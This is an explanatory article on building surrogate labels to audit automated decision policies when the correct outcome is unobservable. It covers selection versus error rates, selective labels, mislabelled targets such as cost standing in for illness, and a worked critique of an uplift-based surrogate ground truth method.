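# Surrogate labels for auditing automated decisions whose correct outcome cannot be observed

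## What an audit needs to know and why the answer is often missing

An audit of an automated decision policy checks how often the policy decides wrongly and whether its mistakes affect one group more than another. Lenders, employers, hospitals, courts and welfare offices use such policies. To count the mistakes, an auditor has to compare each decision with the right answer, but for many decisions nobody has it. Surrogate labels are values that auditors construct to use in its place.

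When a bank's credit model turns down a woman's application for a car loan, an auditor wants to know whether she would have repaid it. She never got the money, so there will never be a repayment history for that loan. When an employment office leaves an unemployed man out of a job-training programme because a scoring tool ranked him too low, the auditor wants to know whether he finds a job without the training and whether he would have found one with it. The office can learn the first by following him for a year, but it has no way to learn the second.

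In both cases the *decision policy* is the rule or model, alone or with human staff, that decides who is selected, approved or treated. Staff matter because they can ignore a model's recommendations. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool suggesting the best labour-market programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so an audit of the tool's suggestions would have measured decisions that hardly anyone carried out.

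The *target label*, written Y, is the outcome or correct answer the audit would use if anyone could observe it. For the loan applicant, Y is 1 if she would repay and 0 if she would not. For the jobseeker, Y is 1 if the training would get him a job he would not otherwise find. A *surrogate label*, written S, is a constructed value the auditor uses in place of Y. It differs from a surrogate model, which is a simpler imitation of a black box and so reproduces the policy's decisions, including the wrong ones. It also differs from a guess at someone's race or sex, which supplies the person's group but not the outcome.

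### Error rates and selection rates

An auditor who has the target labels can measure a policy's errors with two rates. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of people with Y = 1 whom the policy selects. If Y = 1 means that an applicant would repay a loan, the TPR is the share of such applicants who got one. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of people with Y = 0 whom the policy selects. The auditor calculates both rates for each group and compares the groups.

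The TPR is sometimes simple to calculate because the correct outcome can be observed. Doctors can diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, even in hospital patients for whom a warning system raised no alarm. Liu and colleagues cite an outside evaluation in which the widely used Epic Sepsis Model raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis. Its TPR was therefore 33%, which could not be calculated from the alert rate alone.

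The 18% is a *selection rate*, the share of all people whom the policy selects. It can be calculated without a target label, which makes it convenient but is also its weakness. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups and we know who would repay, which a real auditor could not know.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 50 | 50 |
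| Approved, and would repay | 36 | 20 |
| Approved, and would not repay | 4 | 20 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 40% |
| TPR | 72% | 40% |
| FPR | 8% | 40% |

The lender approves 40 people from each group. It picks well in group A, but does no better than random selection in group B. It turns down 30 people in group B who would have repaid, compared with 14 in group A.

Whether an audit would catch this depends on which fairness measure it uses. *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Kadıoğlu and Michalský, 2024) sorts six common measures by whether they need labels. Uplift modelling estimates how much a treatment raises each person's chance of a good outcome. The last column below gives each measure's value for the lender, calculated as group A minus group B, or as B divided by A for the ratio.

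| Measure | What the auditor compares | Needs target labels? | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Difference in selection rates | No | 0 |
| Disparate impact | Ratio of selection rates | No | 1.00 |
| Equal opportunity | Difference in TPR | Yes | 32 points |
| False negative rate difference | Difference in 1 − TPR | Yes | −32 points |
| Predictive equality | Difference in FPR | Yes | −32 points |
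| Average odds | Mean of the TPR and FPR differences | Yes | 0 |

The lender scores perfectly on both measures that don't need labels. It also scores perfectly on average odds, because the TPR and FPR gaps have opposite signs and cancel. An auditor who has labels should therefore report the two gaps separately.

The trouble with selection rates is easy to see in a formula. If a share p of a group has Y = 1, then

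selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

The auditor knows the left side but none of the three quantities on the right. Even if the auditor knew that half of group B would repay, they could conclude only that the group's TPR is between 0 and 80%.

Selection rates can also mislead in the other direction, by differing between groups when the error rates are equal. If a policy has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in both groups, and 60% of one group and 30% of the other would repay, it selects 52% of the first group and 31% of the second, a ratio of 0.60. This gap is not evidence that the policy passed over better applicants for worse ones, though it may still deserve attention, since the difference in repayment may itself come from past unfairness.

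Some rules nonetheless require only selection rates. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers to use an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out the audit's minimum content in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each race or ethnicity and each combination of them, then divides each rate by the highest rate to get an "impact ratio". In the department's worked example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), which gives women an impact ratio of 0.979. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category scoring above the median.

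These calculations don't measure whether the selected candidates could do the job. In the rule's second example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. The calculation doesn't test whether the tool's culture fit score is related to good work. The department's decision to stop there is understandable, since an employer has selection rates for every applicant immediately but will never have performance reviews for the people it turned away.

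The law is still in force. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which orders a study of such tools in city employment, takes its definition of them from the same section of the city code. Enforcement now seems more likely than before. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, advises companies to list their automated employment decision tools because DCWP now has more money and staff for investigations.

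### Potential outcomes

The jobseeker's case is harder than the loan applicant's because it involves two outcomes, only one of which will ever happen. Statisticians use the term *potential outcomes* for what would happen to one person under each possible decision. For the jobseeker, these are whether he would be employed a year from now if the office trains him, and whether he would be if it does not. The method treats both as facts about him. Since a person could be employed or not under each decision, there are four kinds of people.

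| | Finds a job without training | Finds no job without training |
|---|---|---|
| **Finds a job with training** | Would succeed either way | Responder |
| **Finds no job with training** | Harmed by training | Would fail either way |

A *responder* has the good outcome if treated and not otherwise. Marketing departments face the same problem when they decide who should get a discount offer. Kadıoğlu and Michalský list their names for the four types as "persuadables" (the responders), "sure things", "lost causes" and "do-not-disturbs", who would buy the product only if the firm left them alone. A training course could plausibly do harm too, because a person who spends four months in a classroom is not looking for work during that time.

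If the programme exists to help those whom it can help, the responders are the people with Y = 1. Now consider what the office's records can reveal about any one person:

- A trained person who finds a job is either a responder or someone who would have succeeded anyway.
- A trained person who finds no job is either someone harmed or someone who would have failed anyway. Neither is a responder, so Y = 0.
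- An untrained person who finds a job would have succeeded either way or would have been harmed. Again Y = 0.
- An untrained person who finds no job is either a responder whom the office missed or someone the training would not have helped.

So the auditor can use the records to rule a person out as a responder, but never to confirm that someone is one. The TPR here is the share of responders whom the office trained, and the auditor cannot identify any responders, trained or untrained. Waiting longer or keeping better files would not change this.

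The lender is better off because its target label involves only one potential outcome, repayment if approved. A person without a loan has nothing to repay. The lender eventually learns Y for every applicant it approved and lacks it only for those it rejected.

### Four reasons a label is missing

These two cases illustrate two different reasons for a missing label, and there are two more. An auditor should work out which reasons apply before choosing a remedy, because a method that addresses one may not address the others.

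The jobseeker's label is missing because *nobody tried the other decision*. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which sets out these problems in a causal diagram, makes the general point that data show an outcome only for the action somebody chose. This reason applies to everyone the policy affects, whether selected or rejected, whenever the target label compares two decisions.

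The loan applicant's label is missing because the decision prevented the outcome from being recorded. Researchers use the term *selective labels* for records that hold outcomes only for people who received one of the possible decisions. Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 540 of the 600 repay. Error rates calculated on those 600, the only applicants with labels, are useless because the bank approved all of them, which makes the TPR and the FPR both 100% regardless of the bank's skill. The real TPR depends on how many of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid. It is 100% if none would have and 57% if all would have. The real FPR could be anything from 13% to 100%.

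Sometimes the outcome column is complete but the label is still missing, because *the record measures something else*. A health system that wants to find the patients with the greatest medical need may have no measure of need, only of what each patient's care cost. Cost understates need for anyone who is ill and gets little treatment. Guerdan and colleagues note that the two can even move in opposite directions, since enrolling a patient in a treatment programme may raise costs while improving health. This is perhaps the easiest of the four to overlook, because a column of cost figures headed "outcome" has no empty cells to show that the label is missing.

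Finally, *the outcome may not have happened yet*. Universities use predictive tools to identify students at risk of dropping out, and the outcome that matters is graduation. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial of one data-driven advising protocol at Georgia State University, which found a rise of 7 percentage points in the graduation rate. An auditor who arrives in the second year will have plenty of data on grades but very little on graduation. In this case, waiting will provide the missing labels, though the university may have replaced the tool by then.

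The correct outcome is often missing for more than one reason. A bank that rejects someone for a thirty-year mortgage can't observe whether that person would have repaid it, and even if it had approved the loan, the outcome would have taken decades to learn. If the bank also counts one late payment as a failure to repay, its records for the people it approved measure something other than repayment.

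### When recorded outcomes can stand in for missing ones

An auditor faced with selective labels may assume that rejected applicants would have repaid at the same rate as approved applicants who resemble them. This is justified if outcomes are *missing at random*, meaning that whether the records contain a person's outcome depends only on that person's recorded features, and not on the outcome itself once those features are known. In the case of a bank, this means that among applicants who look identical on file, those it approved and those it rejected were equally likely to repay. Despite the name, the assumption does not require the bank to have approved people by lottery.

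A loan officer interviews 100 applicants with identical files and approves 50, of whom 45 repay. If the labels are missing at random, about 45 of the 50 rejected applicants would also have repaid. The TPR would then be 45 out of 90, or 50%, and the FPR would be 5 out of 10, also 50%, which are the rates expected from approving applicants by coin flip.

But suppose the officer learned something real in the interviews, and only 30 of the rejected would have repaid. Then the TPR is 45 out of 75, or 60%, and the FPR is 5 out of 25, or 20%. The auditor's conclusion that the officer lacked skill came from assuming that outcomes were missing at random, which forces the TPR and the FPR to be equal among people with identical files.

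Human decision-makers very often know things that the file leaves out. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a social worker who considers what callers said on the telephone when deciding whether to recommend an investigation of suspected child maltreatment. The auditor cannot use the records alone to test the assumption that they leave out nothing relevant, because the test would need the missing outcomes.

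When a model decides alone, using only features that the auditor can also see, the assumption holds automatically, but the auditor then has no approved applicants similar to the rejected ones. If the model rejects everyone with a credit score below 600, for example, the bank has never lent to anyone with a score of 580. The auditor can only draw conclusions about the rejected applicants by extrapolating from applicants with higher scores.

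## Deciding which outcome the surrogate label should stand for

The first step is to decide what Y = 1 should mean. Every later step takes that definition as given, so if it describes the wrong outcome, the audit will give a wrong answer however carefully the auditor fills in the missing outcomes.

The correct outcome can be defined in several ways for the same programme. Suppose the employment office has $200,000 for training and 400 jobseekers, who fall into four groups of 100 based on its records. Training costs $2,000 a person, except in group B, where it costs $4,000 because people need childcare to attend. Suppose also that we know how each group would fare, and that the course harms nobody.

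| Group | Find a job without training | Find a job with training | Out of work without training | Responders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 15 | 90 | 5 |
| B | 30 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| D | 80 | 82 | 20 | 2 |

If Y = 1 means *need*, it covers the 230 people who would be out of work in a year without training, and they are most common in group A. If it means *gain*, it covers the 57 responders, who are most common in group B. It could also mean that a person belongs to the *best allocation*, the set of people the office should train to get the most additional jobs for its money. The budget can pay for 50 places in group B, which lead to 15 additional jobs, or 100 places in group C, which lead to 20, so Y = 1 for everyone in group C and nobody else. Unlike need and gain, a person's place in the best allocation depends on the budget, the prices and who else applied.

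The same decisions get very different TPRs under the three definitions.

| The office trains | TPR for need | TPR for gain | TPR for best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of group A | 39% | 9% | 0% |
| Half of group B | 15% | 26% | 0% |
| All of group C | 22% | 35% | 100% |

An office that trains group A does best on need but produces only five additional jobs. Its 39% is close to the maximum of about 43%, because there are only 100 places for 230 people.

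The best allocation is a label for the decision rather than its outcome. Thirty people in group C will still be out of work after the course, but the office was right to train them given what it knew. Helzner (2026) makes this distinction between a good outcome and a good decision in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*. He adds that a list of correct decisions takes substantial resources to compile and depends on which experts compile it.

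### Need, gain and whose interests count

Need is the easiest of the three to predict because it involves only what happens without help, and an organisation often has records of that from before the programme began. Many organisations therefore select by need and assume that the worst off will gain most. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) checked this assumption in five randomised trials, on job training, grants to poor families in India, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches and licorice for sore throats after surgery. In most of the trials, people at higher risk gained more on average, but gains varied a lot among people at the same risk.

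Sharma and Wilder then gave their model part of the outcomes in advance, to imitate accurate estimates of gain. With this information, selecting by gain did much better than selecting by need. Without it, most of the trials had too little data to estimate individual gains accurately. An organisation may therefore have good practical reasons to select by need, but an auditor who wants to know whether the programme reaches the people it can help still has to define Y as gain.

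An organisation may also choose need on principle, because it thinks a job matters more to someone who is worse off. In the example, a job for someone in group A would have to count more than four times as much as one for someone in group C for training group A to be the better choice. Sharma and Wilder gave extra weight to people at higher risk and found that selecting by gain usually still did better, provided the estimates of gain were reliable. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) similarly found that a planner allocating cash transfers in Kenya would need extremely redistributive preferences to justify choosing only the most deprived. Their 2022 working paper warned that planners using simpler prediction models could reach different conclusions.

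The auditor must also decide whose outcome to count. The employment office could measure need, gain and the best allocation in jobs, which matter to the jobseeker, or in savings on benefit payments, which matter to the office. When a discouraged man stops claiming benefits without finding work, the office saves money but he still has no job. Repayment is likewise an outcome that matters to the lender. A borrower who repays a loan by falling behind on her rent has Y = 1, though she might have been better off without the loan.

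Some organisations have never decided what they are trying to achieve. Liu and colleagues describe research on priority lists for housing vouchers. The lists combined local ties, health needs and ideas about who deserves help, but followed no stated housing outcome. In such a case the auditor should report error rates for every plausible target, because choosing one would settle a policy question on the organisation's behalf.

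### When cost stood in for illness

The best-known example of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. Health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments, and use algorithms to find those patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

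Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with patients' later costs and how ill they were. The scores predicted cost about equally well for both races. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, probably in part because they had poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. Scores that predicted cost accurately therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

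To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted.

| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
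| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. A larger figure often quoted from the same study, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that swapped healthier white patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The swaps used patients' actual illness, which a real model would have to predict. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) wrongly attributes this larger rise to changing the label.

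Doctors' judgment made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black, which was 19.2%. It would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had enrolled those with the worst predicted health.

Even the illness label measures only need. Health systems assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from care management, and Obermeyer and colleagues did not test that assumption. A patient with six chronic conditions who already gets excellent care may benefit less than a patient with three conditions and no regular doctor.

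The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, it then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score by 84%. NIHCM, a foundation that helped fund the study, reported that the researchers were offering other organisations free help with similar problems. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also tries to avoid choosing between illness and cost, by treating them as two components of one outcome.

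Changing the label can still improve a model less than it appears to. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compared models trained on recorded diagnoses with models trained on laboratory measurements for choosing which 10% of people to test for undiagnosed disease. The model trained on measurements selected 89% of non-white participants with unrecorded diabetes, compared with 32% for the model trained on diagnoses. But it also selected 74% of all non-white participants without a diagnosis, compared with 26%, and only about 3% of those selected by either model had diabetes. The new label directed more tests to a group with more undiagnosed diabetes, but hardly improved the model's ability to tell who within that group had it.

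### Measuring the target and predicting it

Guerdan and colleagues explain how a model can be right about cost and wrong about illness by separating two steps in its construction. A *measurement model* turns the available records into a surrogate label:

S = m(X, D, R),

where X stands for a person's recorded features, D for the past decision and R for the recorded outcome, such as cost. A *prediction model* then estimates S for new people from their features:

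predicted S = f(X).

Developers can test f by holding back some cases and comparing its predictions with their labels. They can't test m that way because they would need Y, so they have to defend it with other evidence, including how well it agrees with other recorded outcomes. Many never write m down and use a column of the records as it stands, which assumes that S = Y. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on people making decisions with algorithmic help and found that 66 made this assumption and also ignored hidden information and the effects of decisions on outcomes.

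Their framework lists five sources of bias in labels. The employment office could run into all of them.

- *Outcome measurement error* is a systematic difference between the target and the record. If the office counts everyone who stops claiming benefits as employed, it counts people who gave up looking.
- *Intervention effects* arise when past decisions changed the outcomes on file. If the office used to train everyone in group B, its records show 40% of them out of work, compared with 50% of an untrained group C. A model trained on these records will rank group B as less needy, although 70% of its members would be out of work without training.
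- *Selective labels* appear if the office follows up only the people it trained.
- *Selection bias* arises when past choices left some kinds of people out of the data. If caseworkers rarely trained anyone over 55, the records hold little evidence of how well training works at that age.
- *Confounding* arises when something unrecorded influenced both the decision and the outcome. If caseworkers chose the most motivated jobseekers, the training will look more effective than it is.

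Measurement error can affect any label, while the other four matter only when the decision can affect the outcome. A tool that estimates the nutrients in a meal does not change the meal, so its auditor only has to consider measurement error.

Developers can sometimes reduce measurement error by how they define the label. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that used visits to homelessness services as a record of homelessness. This record misses people who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas. The developers counted visits over 12 months so that the period always included a winter, when homeless people in the county are most likely to use a shelter. The same definition would miss more people in a warmer place.

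### The Oracle Test

Predicting a surrogate label more accurately doesn't make the label a better measure of the outcome. Suppose two groups each contain 100 seriously ill patients. High costs occur in 90 of these patients in the first group and 50 in the second, and no healthy patient has high costs. If the auditor uses high cost as the label, a model that predicts it perfectly has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0 in both groups. Measured against serious illness, the same model has a TPR of 90% in the first group and 50% in the second.

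Guerdan and colleagues recommend the *Oracle Test*, a thought experiment that makes such problems easier to spot. Chouldechova and colleagues proposed it in 2018, in a study of a child-maltreatment hotline. It involves imagining an oracle that predicts the proxy perfectly and considering what worries would remain. With an oracle for medical cost, patients who rarely see a doctor would still get low scores, because their costs really would be low, and expensive patients whom the programme could not help would still take up places. A lender with an oracle for repayment would still not know whether its loans left borrowers better off, and a court with an oracle for re-arrest would still have to decide how much a defendant's liberty is worth.

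The test takes almost no effort, but it doesn't measure how serious each worry is, and its results depend on who takes part. A hospital's finance department may not think of the patients who distrust doctors. The auditor should include people the policy affects and reconsider the target if a serious worry remains.

### From the missing label to a construction

Once the auditor has chosen a target, the reason its label is missing narrows the choice of method. Selective labeling is one such reason, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, credit, financial auditing and wildlife conservation. If a label is missing for more than one reason, the auditor has to combine methods and accept the assumptions of each.

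| Why the label is missing | Construction | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried the other decision, and the audit needs labels for individuals | Estimate each person's outcome under both decisions from similar people who received different ones | Nothing unrecorded influenced both the decision and the outcome |
| Nobody tried the other decision, but group error rates are enough | Estimate the rates for whole groups without labelling individuals | As above, plus a limit on individual effects, such as that the treatment harms nobody |
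| The records hold outcomes for only one decision, and include everything the decision-maker knew | Fill in the gaps from similar people with recorded outcomes | Outcomes are missing at random, and such similar people exist |
| The records hold outcomes for only one decision, and the decision-maker knew more | Compare strict and lenient decision-makers, or calculate bounds | Strict and lenient decision-makers saw similar cases, or hidden knowledge mattered only up to a stated limit |
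| The record measures something else | Use a closer measure, combine several measures or ask experts | The new label follows the target equally well in every group; for combined measures, their errors are independent |
| The outcome has not happened yet | Predict it from early signals | The decision affects the final outcome only through those signals |

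## Estimating what the other decision would have brought for each person

If nobody tried the other decision, an auditor has to estimate its outcome to label each person. The organisation often has such estimates already, because many policies select people by *uplift*, the estimated gain from treatment. Kadıoğlu and Michalský turn these estimates into labels with a method they call surrogate ground truth, which they published in 2021 and extended in 2024. The method is simple and requires few resources, but it can show a large gap between two groups that a policy treats identically, even when all the estimates are correct.

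### Uplift modelling

The most direct approach uses two models. Model T learns from people who received the treatment and predicts a person's chance of a good outcome with it. Model C learns from people who did not, and predicts the chance without it. For a person with features X,

uplift = T(X) − C(X).

If a jobseeker's T is 0.55 and his C is 0.35, his uplift is 0.20. Among 100 people with his features, the office should expect 20 more to get jobs if all are trained than if none are. But training can change his own outcome only by 1 (if he is a responder), 0, or −1 (if training harms him).

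Some developers fit a single model with the treatment as one of its inputs and run it twice for each person, once with the treatment and once without. Others train a model to predict which of the four types a person belongs to, although no record shows anyone's type. DoorDash, an American delivery company, uses uplift to plan its promotions. It estimates how much each promotion changes a customer's likelihood of ordering, then chooses offers that fit its budget and eligibility rules.

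Both models need data free of confounding. If caseworkers chose the most motivated jobseekers, T's predictions for everyone else will be too optimistic. Random assignment removes this problem. The free software library libuplift collects randomised datasets from marketing, advertising and medicine.

Randomised data also let developers check their estimates. Suppose an office has 1,000 jobseekers with a predicted uplift of about 0.20 and trains a randomly chosen half. If 300 of the 500 trained people find jobs and 200 of the 500 untrained people do, training raised employment by 20 percentage points, as predicted. Uplift and Qini curves extend this comparison to a whole ranking by plotting the additional good outcomes as the treatment reaches people further down the list. These curves are standard checks, but *Rethinking Causal Ranking* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that they don't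 rank people with bad outcomes accurately and can therefore score a biased model above an unbiased one.

### The surrogate ground truth algorithm

The algorithm starts before the treatment and finishes after its results are in.

1. *Score.* Calculate T − C for everyone.
2. *Treat.* Rank people by this uplift and treat the top K%, where K depends on the budget.
3. *Observe.* Wait until the end of the programme and record everyone's outcome, 1 if good and 0 if not.
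4. *Re-score.* Replace one of the two predictions with the recorded outcome. A treated person's surrogate uplift is outcome − C. An untreated person's is T − outcome.
5. *Re-rank and label.* Rank everyone by surrogate uplift. The top K% get S = 1, meaning that the policy should have treated them, and the rest get S = 0.

The auditor then compares the policy's decisions with these labels to calculate the TPR and FPR. Here are the results for five jobseekers and two training places.

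| | T | C | Uplift | Trained? | Found a job? | Surrogate uplift | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Yes | No | 0 − 0.30 = −0.30 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 | Yes | Yes | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 1 |
| Carla | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | No | No | 0.50 − 0 = 0.50 | 1 |
| Dev | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.20 | No | Yes | 0.65 − 1 = −0.35 | 0 |
| Eva | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | No | No | 0.40 − 0 = 0.40 | 0 |

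The office trained Ana and Ben, but S = 1 for Ben and Carla. The measured TPR is therefore 1/2, and the measured FPR is 1/3.

These labels are far from certain. If the models are right and training harms nobody, Ben has a 58% chance of being a responder (0.35 ÷ 0.60), because 25 of every 60 people like him who find work after training would have found it anyway. Carla's chance is only 38% (0.30 ÷ 0.80), so her label is more likely to be wrong than right if it is read as a claim that training would have got her a job.

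The algorithm also fixes the number of people with S = 1 in advance. With two places, it assigns S = 1 to two people, whether the group contains no responders or five. Its labels therefore resemble the best allocation described earlier more than they resemble gain, although its ranking depends partly on chance variation in people's outcomes.

Kadıoğlu and Michalský re-score everyone using updated features and assume that the models rank people consistently at both times. Updating can distort the estimates if the treatment changed the features. For example, a jobseeker who has finished a course may have a new certificate on file. Model C would then predict how well he would do without the course but with the certificate. That prediction would be too high, so his surrogate uplift would be too low.

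### The Starbucks test

To test the algorithm, Kadıoğlu and Michalský needed data showing what each person would do under both decisions. They used records from the Starbucks rewards app, which cover 17,000 customers, about 300,000 events and ten campaigns of discounts, buy-one-get-one-free offers and advertisements. For each campaign, they trained T and C on about 7,500 observations to predict whether a customer would be profitable, and tested the results on about 2,500 later observations.

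They took the missing outcomes from the same customer's behaviour at other times. They counted purchases made while an offer was open as behaviour with treatment, and purchases during the rest of the month as behaviour without it. One customer in their example spent nothing during the offer and $17.15 outside it, so the better decision was to send no offer. They used such pairs to build an "oracle", a hypothetical strategy of making the more profitable choice for every customer. They then measured how much of the profit gap between the uplift model and the oracle the company would have closed by following the surrogate labels.

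| Campaign | Nobody gets the offer | Everybody gets it | Uplift model | Surrogate labels | Oracle | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7,581 | $523 | $6,847 | $7,778 | $7,942 | 85% |
| 8 | $8,662 | $2,745 | $8,697 | $9,077 | $11,126 | 16% |
| 9 | $9,488 | $3,112 | $6,709 | $10,089 | $12,262 | 61% |

When offers went to the top 10% of customers, the labels closed 44% of the gap on average. Campaign 1 was the best case and campaign 8 the worst. The average was 26% for the top 5% of customers, 54% for the top 15% and 65% for the top 20%.

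Part of this improvement only makes up for the weakness of the uplift models. The model's choices earned less than sending no offers in nine of the ten campaigns, and in campaign 1 they did about as badly as choosing 10% of customers at random. In campaign 9, the surrogate labels earned $3,380 more than the model, but $2,779 of that only recovered what the model had lost compared with sending no offers. When the gap is measured from the no-offer strategy instead, the labels closed about 27% of it on average across the ten campaigns.

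The oracle may also be unreliable. A customer who buys coffee with an offer on Monday may skip it on Wednesday because of Monday's purchase, so the two periods can't be treated as two possible versions of the same week. The data are also simulated, according to *Implementing a Profitable Promotional Strategy for Starbucks with Machine Learning (Part 1)* (Lee, 2019), the first of two articles that Kadıoğlu and Michalský cite for the dataset.

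More seriously, Lee's article lists event times in hours but then treats them as days, so a "month" lasts 30 hours and a seven-day offer expires after seven hours. *Target Audience for Direct Marketing in Starbucks Rewards Mobile App*, a student report on the same dataset, says the data come from a 30-day test and converts the offer durations to hours. Kadıoğlu and Michalský describe campaigns over 20 months, so they probably repeated Lee's mistake. If they did, much of what the oracle counts as behaviour without an offer took place while an offer was still open.

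The student report also found that 24,707 of the 76,277 offers were of a type that the customer received more than once. Kadıoğlu and Michalský state that no customer received a campaign twice, and they rely on this to keep the training and test customers separate.

### A policy that chooses at random

A constructed example avoids these data problems and assumes that both models are perfect. An employment office has 500 jobseekers in group A and 500 in group B, and picks 10% of each group for training by lottery. For everyone in group A, C is 0.40 and T is 0.60. For everyone in group B, C is 0.10 and T is 0.30. Training harms nobody, so each group has 100 responders, and the lottery picks 10 of them. The true TPR is therefore 10% in both groups.

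The algorithm ranks the jobseekers as follows.

| Surrogate uplift | Group | Trained? | Found a job? | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | B | Yes | Yes | 15 |
| 0.60 | A | Yes | Yes | 30 |
| 0.60 | A | No | No | 270 |
| 0.30 | B | No | No | 405 |
| −0.10 | B | Yes | No | 35 |
| −0.40 | A | Yes | No | 20 |
| −0.40 | A | No | Yes | 180 |
| −0.70 | B | No | Yes | 45 |

The office trained 100 people, so the top 100 get S = 1. These are the 15 people at the top of the table and 85 of the 300 tied at 0.60. If the auditor breaks the tie at random, the office will have trained about 8.5 of those 85.

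| | People with S = 1 | Of these, trained | Measured TPR | True TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 85 | 8.5 | 10% | 10% |
| Group B | 15 | 15 | 100% | 10% |

The auditor would conclude that the office finds every responder in group B and misses nine out of ten in group A, even though it chose people by lottery. The true TPR of a lottery is easy to work out, so a random policy is also useful as a routine check on other surrogates.

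The error has two causes, one of which is noise in individual outcomes. Each surrogate uplift combines a recorded outcome, which is 0 or 1, with a probability, so it depends heavily on luck. In the example, nobody has a surrogate uplift of 0.20, even though everyone's uplift is exactly 0.20.

The other cause is that the formula depends on the decision the person received. The highest score a treated person can get is 1 − C, and the highest an untreated person can get is T. In group B these maximums are 0.90 and 0.30, so trained people who found jobs fill the top places and the policy's selections appear good. In group A both are 0.60, and the bias disappears. If group A had a C of 0.70 and a T of 0.90, its highest scores would be 0.30 for trained people and 0.90 for untrained people. Everyone in group A with S = 1 would then be untrained, and the measured TPR would be 0 rather than 10%.

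In general, the formula favours treated people when T and C add up to less than 1, and untreated people when they add up to more. Groups with different rates of success therefore get different errors, which makes the formula unsuitable for auditing differences between groups.

The measured TPR also depends on the cutoff. If the auditor gave S = 1 to the top 720 people in the example, they would include all 405 people in group B who received no training and found no job. The measured TPR in group B would fall from 100% to 15 out of 420, or about 4%, and group B would now appear to be the neglected one.

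In the Starbucks data, only 2% to 25% of customers were profitable with or without an offer. This on its own would favour treated customers. But Kadıoğlu and Michalský also rebalanced the training data so that half the cases were profitable. A model trained this way gives an average customer a score near 0.50, even if the customer's real chance of being profitable is 0.10. They describe no step that converts the scores back to real probabilities, so the direction of the bias in their results is hard to predict.

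### Scoring the labels on outcomes they have already used

Such poor labels can earn more than the policy they are meant to judge because the algorithm chooses them using the outcome of each person's actual decision. It tends to keep the offer for treated customers who bought something and to withhold it from untreated customers who did. The Starbucks test then counts those same purchases as profit.

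This can produce an apparent improvement even when there is nothing to learn. For example, suppose 1,000 customers each have a 10% chance of buying with an offer and a separate 10% chance of buying without one. The offer costs nothing, and no recorded feature predicts who will buy, so both models predict 0.10 for everyone. A lottery picks 100 customers to receive the offer, and on average 100 of the 1,000 customers buy.

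The algorithm gives S = 1 to the 10 customers who bought with the offer, and to 90 of those who had no offer and bought nothing. If the company had followed these labels, the same records would show:

- 10 purchases by the customers who bought with the offer and keep it
- 90 purchases by customers who bought without the offer and still don't get it
- 9 purchases by the 90 customers who now get the offer
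- 9 purchases by the 90 customers who now lose it.

That makes 118 purchases. An oracle that knew both outcomes for everyone would get 190, so the labels close 20% of the gap (18/90), even though the models contain no information about who will respond. If 200 customers receive the offer, that share rises to 40%.

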